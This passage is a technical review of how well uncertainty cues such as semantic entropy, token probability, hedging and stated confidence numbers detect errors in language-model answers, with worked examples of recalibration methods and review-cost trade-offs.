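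Ji and colleagues class this as a consistent hallucination, but the ten samples they print are not all alike. Six reach the answer 6. Two set up a calculation with 3 and stop at the length limit. The other two state that a third is 1/3 before they are also cut off, so they might have gone on to the right answer. The grouping method still put all ten together, giving an entropy of zero. If those last two had reached 2/3 and the other eight had reached 6, the entropy would have been 0.50 nats. Agreement with the response would still have been 0.8, high enough for a label of low uncertainty under the cut points used for the composer.

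In another case from the same study, the model was asked what substance a chemist was trying to make when he discovered the dye mauveine. It answered "Quinoline", while all ten samples gave the correct answer, quinine. Entropy was again 0.0 because the samples agreed with one another, but none of them matched the response, so the agreement rate would have revealed the error. Some apparent confident errors are marking mistakes. In one case from this study, the response correctly defined nuclear fission but was counted as a hallucination because the reference answers were all versions of the title "Split".

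Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors more systematically in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong response. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

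They then measured how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. The table averages their AUROC results over four models and two question sets. P(True) is the model's own check of its answer.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy had to fail on the self-consistent errors, because it measures disagreement between samples and Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples agreed. The drop in token probability is more informative, because they did not select errors by that score. The samples for some of these errors might have varied at temperature 1.

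Such errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, as Tan and colleagues suggest, or from misleading patterns. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* studies patterns such as the association between surnames and nationalities. A model that has learned this association could confidently give a composer the wrong nationality. The study found that these errors persisted in larger models and even in models trained to refuse.

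*Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that most uncertainty methods are a form of clustering that measures a model's consistency with itself, not whether its answer is true. This is right in that no number of samples can expose an error the model always makes, but it understates the correlation between consistency and truth. Semantic entropy doesn't check facts, yet its AUROC of 0.88 on errors that vary is very useful.

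A second model may help detect the remaining errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this by training a classifier on a second model's internal activations, which improved detection. They did not test the simpler method of asking another model the same question and comparing answers, but the small overlap suggests it would expose many of these errors.

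### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be wrong when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident wrong answers that contradicted the same model's earlier answers.

Simhi and colleagues first tested what each model knew. The model answered a trivia question once by taking the most probable token at every step, and five more times at temperature 0.5. They counted the answer as known only if all six attempts exactly matched the correct answer. They then put the same question into a different prompt. One version imitated a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answered questions from Alice, a smarter student, in a test that he only needed to pass. If the model now answered wrongly, it had made an error on a question it could answer.

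They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer;
- the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at that point;
- semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty.

For each measure they chose the cut point t that minimised

(errors with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t),

using equal numbers of errors and right answers. With the natural proportions, errors would have been rare, and the best cut point would have been lower and let more of them through. The equal numbers therefore made the test stricter.

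Even at the best cut point, between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as certain, depending on the model, prompt and measure. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a 27B Gemma model. The larger Gemma model was about as certain of its errors as the smaller one. Instruction tuning made models more certain of their errors. With the child prompt, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

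The two prompts also led to confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA questions on which the base Llama model made a confident error under at least one of the two prompts, 27% had one under both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was about 4%.

The 10% to 40% range is a share of errors on questions that passed the knowledge test, not of all errors, so it doesn't show how often a label of low uncertainty would be wrong in ordinary use. The knowledge test is a little lenient, since a model that gives the right answer 80% of the time would get five samples right in a row about 33% of the time. A model that plays Bob might also answer wrongly because the prompt describes a mediocre student. The child prompt doesn't have this problem and still produced many confident errors, so the main finding holds.

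Simhi and colleagues tried three scores as filters, and variation among samples let through more errors than token probability or an entropy score. Bakman and colleagues found the reverse with confidence instructions, so neither sample variation nor token probability is the safer choice in every situation. *HACK* also found that some methods for reducing errors work well on average but do disproportionately badly when the model has the right knowledge and is certain of a wrong answer.

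### When the right answer had substantial probability

In May 2026, Yeom and colleagues reported results for nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on short factual questions. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. They called the error a *commitment failure* if the total was at least 0.2. The last column of the table counts only commitment failures in which the first token was wrong.

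| Model | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong from the first token, share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly despite having learned the correct answer. The larger percentages don't quite support this. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token followed by a wrong one, for example "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. The measure counts all of the probability on "Adam" towards Adam Smith, although Adam Levine may have been the more probable answer from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure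 can't separate the two. The last column avoids this problem and gives a safer range of about 3% to 10%.

The marking may also be too strict. The largest Llama model scored only 45%, which seems low for its size. If some acceptable answers were marked wrong, they would have high probability on the right first token and inflate the figures.

How sure the model was of what it wrote matters more for the label. Among errors that were wrong from the first token, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models. In the base models it stayed near 0.30. Most of these errors would therefore still look doubtful, and a label based on the first token would catch many of them. But the rise with size makes them harder to catch, and it fits the other evidence that post-training increases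 models' confidence more than their accuracy.

Errors were harder to detect in longer answers. When the 9B Qwen model answered 500 questions in full sentences, the probability of the token it wrote ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, even at the point where the answer began.

### Errors that disappear under rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues tested whether errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA persist when the prompt changes. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, none of which added information about the answer.

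They called an error a *semantic illusion* if the model answered any version of the question correctly. If it failed every version, they called the error a *confabulation* when none of the answers admitted doubt, and classed it as expressed uncertainty when at least one did. They did this once with ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The table also gives the average share of each kind that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

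| Kind of error | Share of errors | Missed | Share with invitation | Missed with invitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot because detectors missed half of them in the version with the invitation, although results varied widely between detectors (standard deviation 34 percentage points). Confabulations were only 4% of errors in that version. Multiplying each error type's share of errors by its miss rate gives about 2 missed confabulations per 100 errors, compared with about 23 missed semantic illusions. For a developer, errors that rewording can correct therefore look like the bigger problem.

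The categories are fairly loose. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers any version of the question correctly, yet on the typical question of this kind, Gemma answered only about 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses. Similarly, a single "I don't know" in response to any version counts as expressed uncertainty, so the response a user saw may have contained no warning.

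The study still gives a good reason to vary the prompt when drawing samples. If an error disappears under some rewordings, samples from several paraphrases should disagree more than samples from one. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors reliably. For confabulations, scores computed from the model's internal activations worked better than hedges or agreement among samples, but someone who can see only text can't use those scores.

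### Is a useful correlation enough?

The defender's reply is fairly well supported for short questions with one right answer. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, a larger share of right answers than of errors was above every possible certainty threshold, even though the researchers were looking for exceptions. Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples very well.

However, the correlation may weaken as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, makes 300 errors that vary and repeats 100 errors in every sample. A larger model gets 800 right and makes 100 errors of each kind. Using Tan and colleagues' average AUROCs for semantic entropy, 0.88 for errors that vary and 0.46 for repeated ones, the overall AUROC would be 0.78 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one. It would fall because the larger model makes fewer of the errors that semantic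 entropy detects well.

A reader who relies on the label "low" might not notice any decline. If all right answers and all repeated errors get that label, 14% of the small model's low-uncertainty answers are wrong, compared with 11% of the large model's. But half of the large model's errors are labelled low, compared with a quarter of the small model's. A correlation is enough for a team deciding how best to use limited checking time, but not for a medical or legal service that skips checking whenever the label is low, unless the service can accept an 11% error rate in those answers.

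The reply also fails in settings where most questions are exceptions. In a brainstorming tool, nearly every question has many good answers, so a correlation measured on trivia is almost no help in predicting how the label will perform.

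## How the cues compare with calibrated probabilities

A calibrated probability carries more information than a three-level label, so a developer can weigh it directly against the harm a mistake would do. A developer can turn any of the three cues into a probability by fitting it to a set of answers already checked for correctness, a step called *recalibration*.

### Recalibrating a score

*Temperature scaling* applies the formula for sampling temperature to scores the model has already computed. The developer divides the scores by a number T, turns them into probabilities and keeps the T that best fits the checked answers. The usual measure of fit is the *negative log-likelihood*, which adds up −log of the probability given to each actual outcome. An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident errors lead to a higher T.

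For a single confidence c, the rescaled value c′ satisfies

log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = (1/T) × log(c / (1 − c)).

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, but a confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. Temperature scaling therefore can't calibrate scores that are always above 0.5 when only 20% of the answers are right.

*Logistic regression*, often called Platt scaling in this setting, fits two numbers, a and b, in

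p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))).

Here s can be any score, including an agreement rate or an average token log-probability. If the fit gives a = 4 and b = −1.5, an agreement rate of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.71, and full agreement becomes 0.92. Temperature scaling is the special case in which s is the log-odds of the original confidence and b is 0.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the checked answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy goes the wrong way. In this invented checked set, the answers with agreement of 0.4 were right more often than those with 0.6, so the method pools them:

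| Agreement rate | Right answers | Accuracy | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 of 40 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 0.90 |

With so few distinct scores, isotonic regression is just a lookup table, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared these methods on confidence numbers stated by small models. Each method was fitted on half of the answers and tested on the other half. The table gives the ECE on the test half. It also includes histogram binning, which assigns every answer in a score range the accuracy observed in that range.

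| Method | Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA | Qwen2.5 3B on NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recalibration | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.176 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error only to about 0.30 on the two harder datasets, as expected if about a fifth of the answers were right and no confidence could fall below 0.5. On MMLU, temperature scaling did best and histogram binning made calibration worse.

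*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found a similar result on a programming task. Replacing logistic regression with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by 0.03 at most, but replacing it with temperature scaling raised ECE by up to 0.18. Logistic regression is therefore a sensible default for a single cue.

Averaging over paraphrases can improve calibration even without answers already checked for correctness. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) had models choose among fixed candidates to complete 7,731 factual statements, each worded in five ways. They averaged each model's confidence in its chosen answer over the five wordings, counting zero for any wording where the model chose a different answer. This reduced calibration error from 0.267 to 0.053 for Gemma 3 4B and improved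 calibration for all 17 models that generate text token by token. The average can only lower confidence, so the method suits overconfident models.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

A strictly increasing rescaling, in which a higher score always gets a higher new value, leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score. The same rescaling can change ECE a great deal.

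Suppose a score splits 100 answers into a group of 60, of which 48 are right, and a group of 40, of which 18 are right. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the groups. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both calibration and ranking.

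| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.314 | 0.69 | 0.317 |
| 0.80 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.195 |
| 0.66 and 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.224 |

The raw score in the top row ranks answers as well as the calibrated score below it, but it is very poorly calibrated as a probability. A logistic regression fitted to an uninformative cue would set *a* close to 0 and produce nearly the same constant as in the bottom row. The very low ECEs for logistic regression in *Wired for Overconfidence* therefore don't show that the stated numbers were informative.

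Experiments with real models show the same separation. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Raising the temperature reduced ECE for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on several datasets, but AUROC barely changed.

A rescaling that isn't strictly increasing can change AUROC. Isotonic regression creates ties, which in the agreement example above raise AUROC from 0.742 to 0.750 on the checked answers themselves. Logistic regression can produce a negative slope *a*, which reverses the order of the scores and would turn an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68.

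Temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence when they have more than two options. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025, and those of another 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.38, so the first question now has the higher confidence. The preferred option for each question stays the same.

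### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence is attractive mainly because it already looks like a probability. It also needs only one response and no token probabilities. But models tend to give high, round numbers, which usually need recalibration as much as the other cues do.

The wording of the request for confidence makes a large difference. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared four such requests on three sets of open questions, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. One request asked the model to express its confidence in words, and a fixed list gave each expression a value. The other three asked for numbers. The table shows averages for one run and for confidence averaged over five runs.

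| Request | AUROC, 1 run | ECE, 1 run | AUROC, 5 runs | ECE, 5 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in words | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.146 |
| One number after reasoning | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Numbers for two candidate answers | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Probabilities over several candidates, adding up to 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

Confidence expressed in words did worst on both measures. The best prompt had the model divide its confidence among rival answers, including "none of the above", which may have made it less likely to give 95% to the only answer it had considered. Repeating any of the prompts helped more than switching between them.

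Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared requested hedging with stated numbers on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. In a group of seven models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, hedging had a lower ECE for six but a higher AUROC for only three. The AUROC results varied widely between models. For Claude Sonnet 4, hedging scored 0.82 and the stated number 0.49, while for GPT-5 hedging scored 0.53 and the stated number 0.72.

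Stated confidence is also less well calibrated outside English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on academic questions in African languages and found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The two ECEs were about equal in English. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages.

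A model's stated confidence numbers can be useless on an unusual task. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. The task was to name a secret word, and the stated numbers gave no useful signal for any of the four models. The researchers recovered part of the signal by offering five fixed levels, from "very low" to "very high", and reading the probability the model gave to each instead of letting it write one. A three-level label could benefit from the same method.

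### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model that stated confidence p with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest at p = q. The model therefore earns most by stating its real chance of being right. The reward at that point is q², so better answers pay as well.

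Training cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed (34.5% to 35.8%). A model that stated a probability of 0.358 for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.230, so training must have taught the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some degree, as well as to lower its stated probabilities.

Developers should check what a model was rewarded for when it was trained to state its confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward confidence numbers that match how much the model's own samples agree, and correctness plays a smaller role. If every sample gives the same wrong year, the number that perfectly matches their agreement is 1.

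### Estimators trained on internal states

A small classifier can also predict errors from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes to produce each token. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 512 checked answers, tuned it on another 128 and tested it on 1,024. In all three pairings of model and question set, the classifier had a higher AUROC and a lower Brier score than token probability, semantic entropy and the other scores tested.

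The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it learned from checked answers which patterns go with errors, while the other scores were at most recalibrated. A logistic regression on all three surface cues, fitted to the same 512 answers, would have been a fairer comparison. In tests by Chauhan and colleagues, fitted combinations usually had lower calibration error than any single score.

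A model's hidden states probably contain information that its words don't. Torrielli and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which a simple linear classifier used hidden states to predict whether answers were correct, although the model's written confidence carried almost no information about correctness. But only developers who run an open-weight model themselves can use such a classifier, and they need a new one for each model.

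### The 80-model comparison

Tao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of surface cues with stated confidence numbers, testing 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 hard multiple-choice questions. A single prompt elicited both the number and the hedges, and a program removed the number before a judge model scored how certain the rest of the answer sounded.

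On average, judged hedging beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. The averages hide a large difference between weak and strong models, as these examples show:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: tokens | ECE: hedging | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: hedging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.677 | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
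| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 88% | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.762 |

Hedging performed much better than the alternatives for the weak models. But among models that got more than 75% of the questions right, stated numbers had the higher AUROC more often than hedging did, usually by a small margin. Tao and colleagues' statement that hedging "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is therefore misleading for the models people are most likely to use.

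Across models, the rank correlation between calibration error (ECE) and ranking performance (AUROC) was generally low, and for hedging it was close to zero. In GPT-4.1, for example, token probabilities were the best calibrated of the three scores but the worst at ranking. Tao and colleagues name GPT-4.1 as an example of poor calibration, but that description fits its hedges and numbers much better than its token probabilities.

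The AUROC of hedging was also more than 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. A cue tested on mathematics questions will probably do worse on legal ones.

Tao and colleagues also compared hedging with agreement among ten samples, for Qwen3 models only:

| Qwen3 model | ECE: hedging | ECE: agreement | AUROC: hedging | AUROC: agreement |
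| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.356 | 0.334 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 4B | 0.328 | 0.258 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 14B | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 0.218 | 0.082 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

The paper describes the gain in AUROC from sampling as relatively marginal. The gain is marginal or negative for the small models, but at 32 billion parameters, agreement between sampled answers has an AUROC 0.112 higher than hedging. That difference is larger than hedging's average lead, on which the paper bases its main result.

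### How far to trust the result for hedging

The earlier reasons for caution still apply. The study used one benchmark, its prompt asked for hedges, and malformed answers made hedging look better than it was in the weakest models. The judge was also tested on single sentences with one hedge each, which was easier than its actual task of judging explanations several sentences long.

The researchers excluded up to 5,000 malformed responses from Qwen3-0.6B alone. Exclusions may also have changed the accuracy figures. The paper's text gives Qwen3-235B's accuracy in reasoning mode as 67%, while the full results give 88%, probably because reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens before answering and the full results exclude those failures.

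The closest study to a replication is Terranova, Birch and Ross's *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026). They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and compared token probability, agreement among samples, hedging and stated numbers. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement and hedging, with stated numbers last.

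Both studies found hedges better calibrated than stated numbers, but their results for token probability differ, probably in large part because they measured it differently. Terranova and colleagues took the probability of the answer letter alone and rescaled it over the four options. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token, including those in the explanation, which dilutes the contribution of the answer token. A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore measure them at the answer before concluding that hedges work better.

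Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved ranking but worsened calibration for token probability and agreement, while improving calibration for hedges and stated numbers. Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 results show a similar pattern for token probability: post-training raised AUROC in most cases and ECE in all of them.

### How answer length distorts comparisons

Multiple-choice tests have the advantage that a program can mark a letter right or wrong with little room for error. Open answers are harder to mark, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that how they are marked can determine which uncertainty score performs best.

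Many older studies marked answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Its usual version, F1, penalises extra words. Suppose the reference answer for a composer's birth year is "1874", which is correct. Only one of the four words in the response "It was probably 1874." matches, so its F1 is 0.4. A common cut-off of 0.5 would therefore mark this correct answer wrong. Without "probably", the F1 would be exactly 0.5.

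Longer answers have a lower joint probability and tend to score lower on ROUGE-L. If a study uses the first to measure uncertainty and the second to mark answers, "uncertain" answers will often be marked "wrong", even if both results only reflect length. Hedges also add words, so marking with ROUGE-L could make hedging look like a better sign of error than it is.

Random marking mistakes distort the comparison less than mistakes that depend on answer length, which can raise one AUROC and lower another. Suppose a tenth of the answers marked right are really wrong, a tenth of those marked wrong are really right, and these mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear as 0.74. Every AUROC would move towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so their order should stay the same apart from noise.

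Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores depended on the marking method. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score under word-overlap and embedding-based marking, but came last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks.

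Older rankings that relied on word overlap or embeddings therefore need rechecking, especially where joint probability did well. Santilli and colleagues suspect that joint probability's high rank in a 2023 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues was inflated in this way. Huang and colleagues also measured quality by similarity to a reference, so their results for average and worst-token scores call for similar caution.

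If a language-model judge marks tentative answers more harshly than confident ones, hedges will seem to predict errors better than they do. Removing hedges from the answers before the judge marks them would be a simple precaution.

### What a probability adds to a decision

We can use the earlier example of 1,000 answers to show the value of better information. The 600 answers labelled low uncertainty contain 60 errors, and the 400 labelled medium or high contain 196. Suppose that a review catches every error and that missing an error is five times as bad as reviewing an answer.

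| Policy | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review nothing | 0 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review medium and high | 400 | 60 | 700 |
| Also review the 100 riskiest low answers | 500 | 20 | 600 |

If reviewing an answer costs 1 unit and missing an error costs 5, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%. The 600 answers labelled low uncertainty are wrong 10% of the time on average, so the label gives no reason to review them. But if calibrated probabilities identify 100 of these answers that contain 40 of the 60 errors, those 100 are wrong 40% of the time and the other 500 only 4%. Reviewing the 100 costs 100 units and prevents losses of 200.

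The saving requires both good ranking and the right scale. If an overconfident score gave the 100 risky answers a 3% chance of error and the other 500 a 1% chance, it would rank the groups correctly, but both would be skipped under the 20% rule. Recalibrating the score would fix this. A fourth label with its own cut point would also fix it, because most of the gain in this example comes from splitting a mixed group.

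Probabilities have a clearer advantage when some errors do more harm than others. If the harm from a wrong drug dose is set at 500 and the harm from a wrong birth year at 2, the break-even chances of error are 0.2% and 50%. A system can compare a calibrated probability with either break-even point, if the checked set is large enough to measure chances as small as 0.2%, but no single pair of cut points suits both. A system can also combine probabilities, but it has no similar way to combine "low" labels. For example, five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be right have a 59% chance of all being right.

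### When three levels are enough

Three levels are enough if the system has only two or three possible actions, such as showing, checking or withholding an answer, and mistakes are about equally harmful across answers. Accuracy within each level should also be fairly even, so that no large group of answers needs a different action from the one its label triggers. A developer can test this by splitting the low-uncertainty group in half by score and comparing the two halves' error rates on checked answers.

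Low, medium and high labels also make sense when the cue is coarse. Agreement among five samples has only six possible values, and a hedge is either present or absent. Converting such a cue to a probability such as 0.73 makes it look more precise without adding information.

A small checked set is another reason to stay with three levels, since a few hundred answers are enough to estimate three accuracy figures but not to give a reliable estimate at every point on the scale. If the developer publishes the three figures, each label is also a rough calibrated probability, which in the example is 0.90, 0.65 or 0.30.
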